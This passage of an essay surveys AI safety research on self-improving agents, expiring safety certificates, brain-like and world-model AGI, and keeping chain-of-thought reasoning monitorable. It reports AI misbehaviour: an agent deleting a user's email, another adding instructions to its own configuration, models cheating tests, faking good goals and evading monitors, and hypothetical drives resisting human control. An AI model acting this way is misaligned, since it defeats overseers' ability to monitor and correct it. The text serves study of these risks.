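2. The parent reads the records of its own test results and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks, and archives it if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real Python projects, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version in which the agent that made the changes never improved, and another that kept only the latest working agent, and both did worse. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents, so a system that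 always built on the highest-scoring agent might not have found it.

The improvements also carried over to a different language model. The search had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the original solved 19 per cent of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent.

This process is less open-ended than Tierra because a benchmark defines what counts as progress. Zhang and colleagues say that a truly open-ended version would change its tasks as well. Their system also cannot alter the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Later systems have loosened the restrictions on self-modification. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit its own procedure for self-modification. Others keep the archive but judge agents differently. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*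 (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on whole lines of descent.

The three levels of goals still describe these systems, but they now diverge in different places. The explicit incentive in the Darwin Gödel Machine is a test score, which has the familiar problem of leaving something out. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks ignore safety, small faults could grow over successive generations. In Tierra, the search produced whatever drives the programs had, but the Darwin Gödel Machine never retrains its language model, so its agents' own incentives come mainly from the company that trained the model. Zhang and colleagues hope that later versions will rewrite their own training, which would let the search shape those incentives too.

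### A safety certificate that expires

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue that these systems need their own safety research before anyone deploys them widely. They borrow their definition of open-endedness from Hughes and colleagues. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as programs, designs or behaviours, and an observer tries to predict what comes next. *L*(*s*, *t*) is the observer's expected error in predicting the artifact made at time *t* after watching up to time *s*.

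The system is *novel* if, for any times *s* < *t*, there is a later time *u* with

*L*(*s*, *u*) > *L*(*s*, *t*).

In other words, an observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict further on. The system is *learnable* if, for any *s* < *t* < *u*,

*L*(*t*, *u*) < *L*(*s*, *u*),

so that watching for longer always improves the prediction. An open-ended system has both properties. A television showing random static isn't open-ended, because once the observer has learned the pattern of the noise there is nothing new to find. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels isn't either, because earlier channels don't help anyone predict the next one.

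Sheth and colleagues then add harm. Let *R*(*s*, *t*) be the harm that an observer at time *s* expects from the artifact made at time *t*, and let ε be the most harm that people will accept. A safety certificate issued at time *s* expires if, for some *s* < *t* < *u*,

*R*(*s*, *t*) ≤ ε but *R*(*s*, *u*) > ε.

Suppose a system designs chemicals and the acceptable expected harm is at most 1. If an inspector expects a harm of 0.2 from next week's design and 3 from next year's, approval for next week should not extend to next year. If a system's outputs came from a fixed distribution, the expected harm would be the same at every date, so its approval could not expire in this way.

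The condition captures a real difference from ordinary testing, but it does not follow from open-endedness. A program that composes tunes might surprise its listeners forever without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues similarly concede that novelty and learnability alone cannot establish a parallel condition for alignment. The formula also covers only dangers that the inspector can foresee at time *s*, because both estimates are made then. It leaves out the more worrying case of an inspector who expects little harm next year and is wrong.

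Learnability gives some reason for hope, because if watching the system improves people's predictions, they can renew the certificate with better information each time. Hughes and colleagues add that a system whose products people can no longer understand has stopped being open-ended for them, so its developers have a practical reason to keep it understandable. But people may learn to predict a system too slowly to stop it, so Sheth and colleagues want oversight to continue while it runs. Monitors that need little compute would check everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable ones. Developers could also limit how much each artifact may differ from the last.

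They also claim that nobody can maximise speed, novelty and safety together, and that improving any two necessarily harms the third. They don't prove this, but illustrate it with OpenClaw, a platform for autonomous agents that reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days. Its registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400, and an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. These figures suggest that OpenClaw grew faster than its security, but that also happens with ordinary software.

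Sheth and colleagues answer three opposing views. One is that groups of agents will develop cooperation by themselves. Sheth and colleagues reply that coordination in a controlled setting may not last in a long, loosely constrained run, and that groups can also amplify failures. Another is that open-ended methods help find weaknesses in other AI systems. They accept this but say that the same ability to adapt can produce failures nobody has tested for.

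Sheth and colleagues reply less satisfactorily to the remaining view, held by sceptics, that constraints on open-ended systems may not work or may remove what makes the systems useful. They say they want early safety analysis without broad constraints on development. This addresses the worry about losing the benefits but does not show that any constraint would work, a question Ecoffet and colleagues had left open. It also fits poorly with Sheth and colleagues' opening statement that people must address the risks "before further development".

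### What survived from 2020

| Point | Ecoffet and colleagues, 2020 | Sheth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical system | Agents evolving or learning in simulations | Agents built on language models |
| Central conflict | Creativity against control | Speed, novelty and safety |
| Agents that depart from their incentives | Dangerous, but sometimes desirable | A form of misalignment |
| Early harms | Failures when agents leave a simulation | Software agents that lose instructions or change their own settings |
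| Obstacle to understanding | Unfamiliar neural networks | Long histories that nobody can reproduce |
| Proposed tests | Forked runs and selective discovery | Tests that change along with the system |

The conflict between creativity and control carried over best into later work. Sheth and colleagues list it among their main risks, citing the 2020 paper. They also use evolution to explain how agents acquire their own drives, using a taste for sugar as the example. They leave out the hopeful part of that analysis, that agents might improve on the incentives that produced them.

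The forecast about early harms was less accurate. In 2020 Ecoffet and colleagues expected many near-term dangers to come from moving agents from simulation into the real world, because running a search in the real world was too expensive. They suggested studying this cheaply by training POET's agents in one simulation and testing them in another with slightly different physics. Their reasoning makes sense for robots, but a software agent can act on a real inbox as easily as on a test one, so its developers face no comparable obstacle.

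Sheth and colleagues describe an incident in which an OpenClaw agent was working on a user's email when its working memory filled up. The software condensed the memory and lost an instruction to ask before acting. The agent began deleting messages, and the user could not stop it remotely. This is a rather weak example of open-ended search, because the agent wasn't looking for anything new. But it does fit the more general warning from 2020 that agents can fail in conditions their designers did not prepare for.

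In another of their examples, which is closer to the subject, an OpenClaw agent reportedly set up a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. The three levels from 2020 describe this case fairly well, because the agent altered part of what guided it.

It is unclear whether anyone has run the forking or selective-discovery experiments as Ecoffet and colleagues designed them. Sheth and colleagues report no results from either, and say that existing benchmarks don't capture how open-ended systems change. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes forking easier in one respect, because it archives every working agent and researchers could restart from any of them. But a full run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, so 20 copies forked halfway through would need about 20 weeks of running time in total.

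The 2026 paper suggests keeping a search near behaviour that people already know to be safe, which is similar to selective discovery. Zhang and colleagues instead tested their new agents in an isolated environment with strict time limits. Avoiding bad designs matters less with this approach, provided that the isolation holds.

### Who used the early analysis

The 2020 paper reached people who build these systems, partly because some of them wrote it. Clune also co-wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, which cites the earlier one. Lehman helped bring language models into evolutionary search, and Sheth and colleagues thank him for discussing their paper with them. Hughes and colleagues also cite the 2020 paper, and urge researchers to develop open-ended systems and their safety together.

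It is harder to find a design that changed as a result. Besides isolating their agents, Zhang and colleagues monitored them and recorded every change to the agents' code. A careful team would probably have taken these precautions anyway, and their paper cites the 2020 analysis for the risks of self-improving AI, not as the source of its safeguards. Ecoffet and colleagues gave developers questions, whereas RLHF gave them a technique that improved their products. The questions were unlikely to lead anyone into a bad design, but they were also easy to cite without answering. On the available evidence, the 2020 analysis had more effect on how later authors describe the risks than on how anyone builds the systems.

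Lock-in does not explain this, since developers still change these systems freely. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a future system might contain a part it cannot modify, which would check the rest of the system and stop it if necessary. Hyperagents, which Clune also helped to write, appeared the following year and made more of the system editable. A developer deciding how much to leave fixed could get much more help from a measurement of how far forked runs diverge than from a general warning that they might.

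## Brain-like and world-model agents that nobody has yet built

Researchers could run small open-ended searches in 2020, but other safety researchers do conditional research on methods that nobody can run yet. Steven Byrnes has worked for years on the safety of one such method, which he calls brain-like AGI. Yann LeCun, a co-inventor of deep learning, has published a sketch of a similar machine. He thinks it is too early to worry about controlling machines more intelligent than people, but he says his design would be controllable.

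### A learner with built-in drives

Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" to mean software that is intelligent for the same reasons people are, whether its programmers copy the brain's methods or reinvent them. He divides the brain into two parts. The learning part, mainly the cortex, builds a model of the world from experience, and he thinks it uses roughly the same algorithm for sight, movement, language and reasoning. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives that make people enjoy food, dislike pain and seek friends.

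AI researchers would call this a form of model-based reinforcement learning. A world model predicts what will happen, a critic learns to estimate how much reward a situation will eventually bring, and a planner looks for actions that the critic rates highly. The reward comes from the drives, which programmers have to write. Byrnes guesses that the human drives would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are.

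Programmers want a brain-like AGI to have particular motives, but they choose only its drives. For example, a liking for sugar is a simple drive, but whether someone with that drive ends up wanting to open a bakery depends on everything else that person learns. Byrnes expects that, unless somebody solves this problem, a brain-like AGI will have motives very unlike a person's, and probably dangerous ones.

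Jeff Hawkins, who studies the brain to build AI, has suggested that the problem need not arise, because intelligence is like a map and has no goals of its own. Byrnes answers that people will want AGI to invent things and design factories, which takes planning and trial and error. He adds that a system without curiosity or some other motive would learn very little. He also doesn't expect kindness to appear by itself. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. Some sociopaths are highly competent, so intelligence does not require concern for others.

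### What can be studied before the algorithm exists

Byrnes tries to ask questions whose answers don't depend on the missing details. He studies which signals train the system and where they come from, much more than how the system adjusts in response. He also assumes that the world model and the critic will be separate pieces of software. Each might contain a trillion numbers that nobody can interpret, but programmers would know what each piece was for and could use that knowledge to design safeguards.

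Much of Byrnes's research concerns the drives behind human kindness. Neuroscientists have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that are central to aggression, and others that are central to caring for young or longing for company after isolation. Byrnes expects the same to be true of people. He also thinks researchers can start developing ways to read what a learned model contains now.

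Byrnes would study the cortex's exact learning algorithm last, because knowing it would help people build AGI but hardly help them make it safe. Dileep George, a researcher at DeepMind, largely agrees with Byrnes about how AGI will work but is trying to discover that algorithm. Byrnes wants him to work on motives first.

Other work, such as checking each line of an AGI's source code for bugs or writing tests for it, has to wait until the code exists. Byrnes also expects that people will notice some important facts about AGI only while building it.

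### The endgame argument

In *Endgame safety for AGI*, Byrnes uses "endgame safety" to mean safety work done just before, or even after, people start running algorithms that could get irreversibly out of control. He has said he wouldn't be too surprised if it made up 90 per cent of the useful hours of AGI safety work, but he rejects two conclusions that people might draw from this.

One argument is that researchers should hurry towards the endgame so they can start the important work. Byrnes replies that the endgame will come anyway, and will be a rush whether AGI arrives in 5 years or 50. He compares bringing it forward by ten years to putting every safety researcher to sleep for ten years, because they lose that time for all their other work.

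One reader complained that hardly anyone believes the argument in this form. A more careful version is that reaching AGI sooner would leave more time to study weak AGI systems, because there would be less spare computing power. If chips keep improving while algorithms lag behind, the first AGI could use a huge surplus to become far more capable almost at once. Byrnes thinks the world already has more than enough computing power for a sudden jump, and that nobody can predict which obstacle will be overcome last. His reply weakens the case for hurrying, but it depends on a guess about hardware that he calls controversial.

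The other conclusion is that safety work should wait because later researchers will know much more, which Bostrom's model of deployment also assumes. Byrnes agrees that they will know more but thinks they will be short of time, since a less careful competitor may deploy first. Ord's serial depth matters here because a conceptual problem that needs six years of successive steps can't be solved in a two-year endgame, whatever the budget. Persuading other scientists of a counterintuitive idea also takes years, as does building and testing complicated tools.

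Researchers may be able to reproduce a failure on demand and still not know how to prevent it. If they penalise a system for deceiving them, it may learn only to avoid getting caught, and for a while they could not distinguish this from honesty. If the only remedy is a different architecture, they will find this out too late to build one.

Automated researchers might shorten some of these delays, because they can work through successive steps faster than people. But conceptual research is poorly suited to automation, since Bowkis and colleagues expect people to be bad at checking it.

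### Fermi's control rods

In a discussion about slowing down AI, a reader told Byrnes that almost every technology had crippling flaws in its first version, however long people had studied it beforehand. Byrnes gave Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor as a counterexample. Before he built the reactor, Fermi thought of control rods, which slow the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons, and they worked.

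The reader replied that turning the idea into a working rod probably took more than 99 per cent of the labour. This may be right, but Byrnes's argument requires only that some of the work be possible in advance, and the early part mattered a great deal here. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that Fermi's team already knew that a small share of neutrons emerge late. As long as the chain reaction depends on these late neutrons, it grows slowly enough for people to control. Fermi therefore stopped at a multiplication factor of 100.06 per cent, so every 10,000 neutrons produced 10,006 in the next generation. The radioactivity doubled every two minutes and had increased about 16,000 times when he shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. If he had gone roughly 0.65 per cent past the critical point, the reaction would have kept growing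 without the late neutrons, and far too quickly to control.

Byrnes doesn't claim AI safety has reached this stage. In his version of the story, Fermi has the idea of a control rod but doesn't know of a material that absorbs neutrons. While he tests materials, a company learns to purify uranium and builds larger and larger piles, on the theory that this will make control rods easier to test. But Fermi already has a problem he can work on and only needs more time.

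### LeCun's aircraft

LeCun argues that safety researchers do not yet have a problem they can work on. In May 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, a researcher leaving OpenAI called for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people. LeCun replied that such work first required "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat", as Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* recounts. He says cats have a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory and some ability to reason and plan.

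LeCun then imagined someone in 1925 who urgently wanted to control aircraft that could carry hundreds of people over the oceans at nearly the speed of sound. In the text reproduced in Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun*, he says it "would have been difficult" to make such aircraft safe before the turbojet was invented, not that it would have been impossible. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes another version, about turbojets in 1920.

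The analogy is strongest where safety depends on details. An engineer in 1925 could not have tested the parts of an engine that nobody had designed, but could have studied stalling or landing in fog, which are dangerous in any aeroplane. Byrnes is looking for the equivalent in AI, a problem that will still exist whichever AI method somebody invents.

LeCun also expects safety to come from repeated improvement. In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he says that decades of careful engineering made airliners very safe. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) reports that modern commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but that deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold. It also warns that AI is developing faster than human institutions can adapt.

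The disagreement is mainly about whether people will survive their early mistakes and have time to learn from them. A plane crash kills the people on board, but other engineers can still find the cause. Byrnes worries about an AGI that escapes control permanently, leaving nobody able to fix the next version. LeCun considers a sudden leap in ability "utterly impossible", according to a comment on *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, so he expects plenty of warning from weaker systems. The history of aviation is a poor guide to AGI if he is wrong.

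### A planner with built-in costs

*ARYA* (2026) summarises the six-part system that LeCun described in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A perception module estimates the state of the world, and a short-term memory keeps track of it. An actor proposes actions, a world model predicts their results, and a cost module evaluates those results. A configurator sets the objectives for each task.

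The world model predicts an abstract description of what will happen, not every pixel. For example, a driver needs to predict whether the car ahead will turn, but not how each leaf on the roadside trees will move. LeCun calls this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

The cost module contains an intrinsic cost function, which the programmers fix and which gives a single number for the agent's "discomfort", and a trainable critic, which predicts that number's future values. The agent searches for the actions with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a household robot can fetch a cup by a short route with a time cost of 2 or a long route with a time cost of 5. If the short route passes close to a toddler and the programmers have assigned a cost of 50 to doing so, the robot takes the long route.

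This is why LeCun thinks the design would be controllable. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports his view that future systems will be safe by construction because they will pursue explicit objectives within built-in guardrails. In a talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasts this with large language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model has learned from examples how to behave, whereas the robot works out the cost of each plan before it acts. This is an advantage, but it depends on the robot correctly predicting that it will pass near the toddler, and on the designers having accounted for toddlers.

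### Byrnes's objection to the cost module

In 2023, Byrnes argued that LeCun's paper leaves the most important part of the design unsolved. LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost might include pain, hunger and curiosity, along with social drives such as enjoying human company and praise. Byrnes says that pain, hunger and curiosity would work against human control. A robot that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it recharging, and a curious robot has a reason to prevent people from keeping it somewhere dull.

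The social drives are supposed to counteract this, but the paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how somebody might build them. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and answer, on a scale of 1 to 10, five questions such as whether anyone nearby is joyful, in pain or praising the robot. Programmers train a neural network to predict a weighted average of the answers, then freeze the network and install it in the cost module.

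Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people to beds and keeps them on a heroin drip, so that they constantly thank it. The people are joyful, close by and full of praise, and nobody is in pain, so the network might give the scene a perfect score. He doesn't claim the AI would necessarily do this, but sees nothing in the design that rules it out.

The frozen network and the critic would both have to judge situations unlike any in their training. The network scores these situations, and the critic predicts the scores for plans the AI has never tried. Ordinary testing would miss many of the errors that the planner would find, because the planner searches for plans with unusually good scores. Suppose the critic badly overrates one plan in a million. A tester who tries 1,000 plans at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding such a plan. A planner that considers ten million will find about ten,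 and will probably choose one of them because the error makes it look best. A similar problem arose when GPT-2 was trained on human preferences and produced gibberish that its reward model scored highly.

Readers proposed several fixes. One pointed out that the cost module would receive the world model's internal description of a scene, not raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might help the cost module with unfamiliar scenes. But people would have to label descriptions they couldn't read, and the descriptions would keep changing as the world model learned, while the cost module stayed fixed. Another suggested training a model on large amounts of text and video to predict how a typical person would feel. Byrnes answered that developers would do this anyway before using the human labels, and that it wouldn't remove the problem. Penalising unfamiliar plans might help, but the obvious penalties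 would also stop the AI from learning or inventing anything new.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* gives the longest of these replies. It suggests that the AI rely more on explicit scientific theories, including theories of psychology and ethics, than on the critic's intuitions. People and AI systems would then keep comparing their theories and dealing with disagreements. The post calls these measures responses rather than solutions, which is fair, since a planner could also exploit a mistake in a theory.

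Byrnes and LeCun both draw conclusions about a machine that nobody has built, but Byrnes's conclusion requires less evidence. A sketch of the machine can show that a necessary part is missing, but not that the finished machine will be safe, because that depends on the missing part. LeCun can reasonably say that explicit cost functions give engineers a better place to put safety rules than fine-tuning does. Calling the result safe by construction is a much stronger claim, and it is hard to reconcile with his view that nobody yet has a design worth worrying about.

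LeCun and Byrnes also disagree about what to do next. LeCun thinks AI can be made safe through continuous refinement, as cars and turbojets were. Byrnes compares building these agents to breeding a new intelligent species, and thinks researchers should stop all other work on them until they know how to make that species care about people.

### World models in 2026

LeCun has since left Meta and started a company, AMI Labs, to develop his approach. The company had raised more than $1 billion by April 2026, according to Brown University (2026). Researchers have built several parts of the design. *Einstein World Models* (2026) cites two systems that LeCun helped create. LeWorldModel is a JEPA that learns directly from pixels, and Causal-JEPA models a scene as separate objects.

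Agents that learn with a world model already exist. *ARYA* describes DreamerV3 as the template for later systems. DreamerV3 combines a model that predicts future states with a reward predictor, an actor and a critic, and it can train on its own predictions. But it learns to pursue a reward that the task supplies, so its success is weak evidence about whether anyone can write drives that would produce good motives in a far more capable agent.

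Safety researchers also use world models to monitor agents that run on language models. Most guardrails judge only the agent's current situation and next action. *SafePred* (2026) uses a world model to predict risks further ahead. It reports that an agent may repeat a dangerous action even after the world model has predicted the danger, so it also turns the prediction into guidance for the agent.

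*DreamGuard* (2026) builds safety into the training of the world model. The model first learns how an agent's actions usually unfold. It then learns from labelled examples to estimate both the immediate hazard and the risk that has built up over the steps so far. The system combines these estimates to decide whether to intervene.

Such predictions can fail too. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) concludes that guards based on prediction do not always help. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) cites research on attacks against world models, including hidden triggers planted in models for self-driving cars. An attacker who can mislead the world model may also mislead a guard that relies on it.

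Researchers have therefore designed some world models with safety in mind, but mainly ones that guard another system. LeCun's plan is different because the agent itself weighs costs whenever it chooses an action. DreamGuard bears even less on Byrnes's problem, because it learns to recognise hazards that people have labelled and doesn't give the agent a reason to care about avoiding them.

### If the method never arrives

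Large language models, or something that grows out of them, may reach AGI first. Byrnes and LeCun both doubt this, but Byrnes takes the possibility seriously enough to want other people to prepare for it. Little of his own work would carry over to such a system. He says that most research on aligning language models has no bearing on his work, and that one of his posts would be "utterly useless" to those researchers. By his rough test, his results probably won't apply unless the eventual system uses model-based reinforcement learning with an actor and a critic.

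An unlikely method can still deserve attention if few people study it. Suppose brain-like AGI has a 10 per cent chance of being the method that matters and will receive 200 researcher-years of safety work, while language models have a 90 per cent chance and will receive 20,000. Under Cotton-Barratt's rule that an extra year is worth less in a field that receives more effort, a year spent on brain-like AGI is worth (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (20,000 ÷ 200), or about 11 times as much. If only a tenth of that year's work remains relevant to the system eventually built, the ratio falls to about 1.1. These figures are invented, but they show that the case for studying brain-like AGI depends on how relevant the work remains as much as on the chance that the method arrives.

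*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* gives a reason to study LeCun's design even if nobody ever uses it. Safety researchers may soon have to judge proposals written by AI systems, and finding the faults in a human proposal is good practice. The benefit is modest, and researchers could get it from many other designs.

### Whether the research helps to build the method

Studying how a future AI would work can also bring it closer. Byrnes often declines to tell other safety researchers how he thinks AGI will work. He says the information is useless if he is wrong, and might help somebody build AGI sooner if he is right. When they protest that they need the answer for their safety research, he suggests they work on something else for now, or prepare for each possible answer.

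He chose to study drives before the cortex's algorithm for the same reason, but this research could still help someone build AGI, because he thinks an AGI may need curiosity to work at all. Learning how to shape its motives would also make brain-like AI more attractive to companies, as RLHF did for language models. But companies could already sell access to GPT-3 before RLHF, whereas better motives would have little commercial value until somebody built a brain-like system that could use them.

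Keeping ideas private also has drawbacks, and Byrnes concedes that secrets may be "a giant awful mess". Other researchers can't correct mistakes in an idea they have never seen, and few experiments can expose those mistakes when the method hasn't been built.

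## Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Byrnes and LeCun study machines that nobody has built, while other safety researchers want to keep the reasoning of existing language models readable. Since 2024, many of these models have written out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before answering. People can read it to check for deception or dangerous plans. Another method, latent reasoning, carries the reasoning forward as vectors, which are long lists of numbers that nobody can reliably read. If developers switch to it, they may lose one of their few ways to see why a model acts as it does.

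### Two ways to reason without writing

To choose each token (a word or part of a word), a language model passes numbers through a stack of layers, and the number of layers limits how many steps of reasoning it can do in a row. It can reason for longer by writing down an intermediate result and starting again at the first layer with that text in view. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* imagines an evil plot that takes 1,000 layers of processing. A model with 100 layers would have to write something down at least nine times, and a model with 200 layers at least four times. A model with 1,000 layers could finish the plot without writing anything.

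*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), a method that lets a model reason without writing out its steps. A model normally turns the numbers from its last layer into a token, then turns that token back into numbers to begin the next step. Coconut skips both conversions and feeds the last layer's numbers straight back in as the next input. The model returns to ordinary text to answer.

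The team first trained GPT-2 on problems with written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with one or two vectors, then the first two steps, and so on until no written reasoning was left. They scored the model only on the remaining text, so the vectors could hold anything that helped predict it, even if that didn't match the deleted words.

| Training | School mathematics (GSM8k) | Logic puzzles (ProsQA) |
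|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's stages without the vectors | 21.6% | 95.5% |

In the logic puzzles, a model has to find a path through a web of invented categories. Coconut did much better than written reasoning, using about 14 vectors and tokens in total instead of 49 tokens. Hao and colleagues found that one vector could represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written solution has to commit to one. But a model that went through the same training stages without any vectors did almost as well, so most of the gain probably came from the training schedule.

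The vectors helped more in mathematics, though written reasoning was still better. When the team left out the stages and trained the model on vectors from the start, it scored 14.4 per cent in mathematics, no better than a model trained only on answers. Coconut therefore needed readable reasoning to learn from. Training was also hard to speed up with more chips, because the model had to compute its vectors one after another.

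In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) took a different approach, called recurrent depth. Their model's first two layers turn text into vectors, and its last two turn vectors into a prediction of the next token. The model can run the four layers between them repeatedly. Running them 32 times makes the model 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers deep, although it has only eight distinct layers. The number of repeats varied at random during training, so a user can choose more for a harder problem. The method needs no examples of written reasoning.

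The model had 3.5 billion parameters, and its scores on reasoning tests improved with more repeats until it was using as much computation as a model with 50 billion. Scores on easy tasks stopped improving after fewer repeats than scores on mathematics. Geiping and colleagues call the model a proof of concept, and they had the resources for only one large training run. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each repeat delays the answer, and that in standard software the memory a model needs for earlier text grows with the number of repeats.

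Coconut replaces written steps, while a recurrent-depth model still produces a token after each set of repeats but needs fewer tokens, as a model with more layers would. A few repeats therefore reduce the amount of readable reasoning, and unlimited repeats could remove it.

### Why developers might switch

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits of information. A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many. The gap is larger in Geiping's model, where a token carries at most 16 bits and the vector passed between repeats can hold 84,480.

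These are maximum capacities, and much of a vector may be noise or repetition. In Coconut's mathematics test, six vectors helped less than about 25 written tokens. At each step, a model can also use the internal numbers it computed for earlier text, as well as the tokens themselves. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that in a standard model, only the written text can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one. Long reasoning has to pass through this narrow channel, so developers have a reason to widen it.

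Designs that hide a model's reasoning can save money. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, cites studies in which models with recurrent depth matched standard ones while using 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that writes more can match a larger one that writes less, and is easier to monitor, but takes more computation to run. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax".

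### The request to developers

Korbak and Balesni wrote their paper in July 2025 with about 40 co-authors, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They proposed that developers use automated monitors to read a model's reasoning and flag anything suspicious, so people could block or review what the model was about to do.

They gave two reasons to expect this to work. First, a model has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks because it cannot hold enough of it in its layers, and the most serious harms, such as sabotage that avoids detection, probably need long planning. Second, models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too. This is less dependable, since a model could stop doing it, but it had already proved useful. Models that cheated on tests or obeyed malicious instructions on a website often wrote in their reasoning that they were doing so. Reading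 the reasoning also helped researchers notice faulty tests and models that were only pretending to have good goals.

Korbak and colleagues listed four developments that could end this:

- Much more reinforcement learning, with rewards only for right answers, could let the reasoning drift away from normal language.
- Developers could train the reasoning itself to be shorter or more polite, which might make it a worse record of how the model reached its decision.
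- Training the final answers to please people could affect the reasoning indirectly, because the same network produces both.
- New architectures, including Coconut and recurrent depth, could make writing unnecessary.

They asked developers to create tests of monitorability, publish the results in the safety reports for new models, and consider those results when deciding what to train and release. For example, a developer whose model became less monitorable during training might return to an earlier version. A developer that chose an architecture without readable reasoning should explain why.

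These requests left developers a lot of freedom. A company could adopt latent reasoning and still meet them by publishing an explanation. Korbak and colleagues did not ask for a firm promise to leave the reasoning alone, because that would rule out some ways of training it directly that they thought might make models much safer.

### What OpenAI did

OpenAI had already addressed part of the problem in March 2025, when *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* advised developers not to put strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning. A model rewarded for reasoning that satisfies a monitor may learn to leave its intentions out of the text and still misbehave.

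OpenAI's stated practice is to hide a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score its work during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's admission that it had accidentally broken this rule in some training of recent models, letting graders see the reasoning. OpenAI presented evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. OpenAI acted in the spirit of the 2025 paper by publishing the error and letting outsiders assess the evidence.

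OpenAI also built the tests the paper had requested. Its early results were fairly reassuring. Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not seem to reduce monitorability much overall. But on some tasks that models could do with little written reasoning, the reasoning became shorter during training and monitorability fell. OpenAI later released many of the tests for other developers to use and added results to its reports on earlier models, going back to o3.

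Another set of tests measured controllability, or how often a model can follow instructions about its reasoning, such as explaining a genetics problem without writing "chromosome". Low scores are better for safety because a model that cannot control its reasoning will have difficulty hiding anything. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, noted the mistake, then used it four more times. OpenAI announced the result under the title *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

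The reassurance did not last long. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, followed such instructions 60.9 per cent of the time when its reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives comparable figures of 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor, and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. (The GPT-5.4 figure comes from longer reasoning, which is harder to control, so it isn't directly comparable.)

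OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less monitorable than Sol. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text. It also reported that Astra behaved better than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. That is encouraging, but a low number of flags is less reassuring when a model leaves less evidence of its intentions.

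### The dispute over Astra's design

Two days before the release, The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper, did not deny it, but replied that OpenAI had limited the technique and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model with this limit still has to write down much of its reasoning. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors.) Pachocki also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

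His argument is sound but incomplete. A model that repeats its layers is no deeper than one with twice as many layers, and nobody had objected when companies added layers to their models. But in the example of the evil plot, doubling the depth cuts the number of necessary notes from nine to four. According to Kahn, several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. Competitors may use more recurrent depth once one company has gained from a little of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide technical standard.

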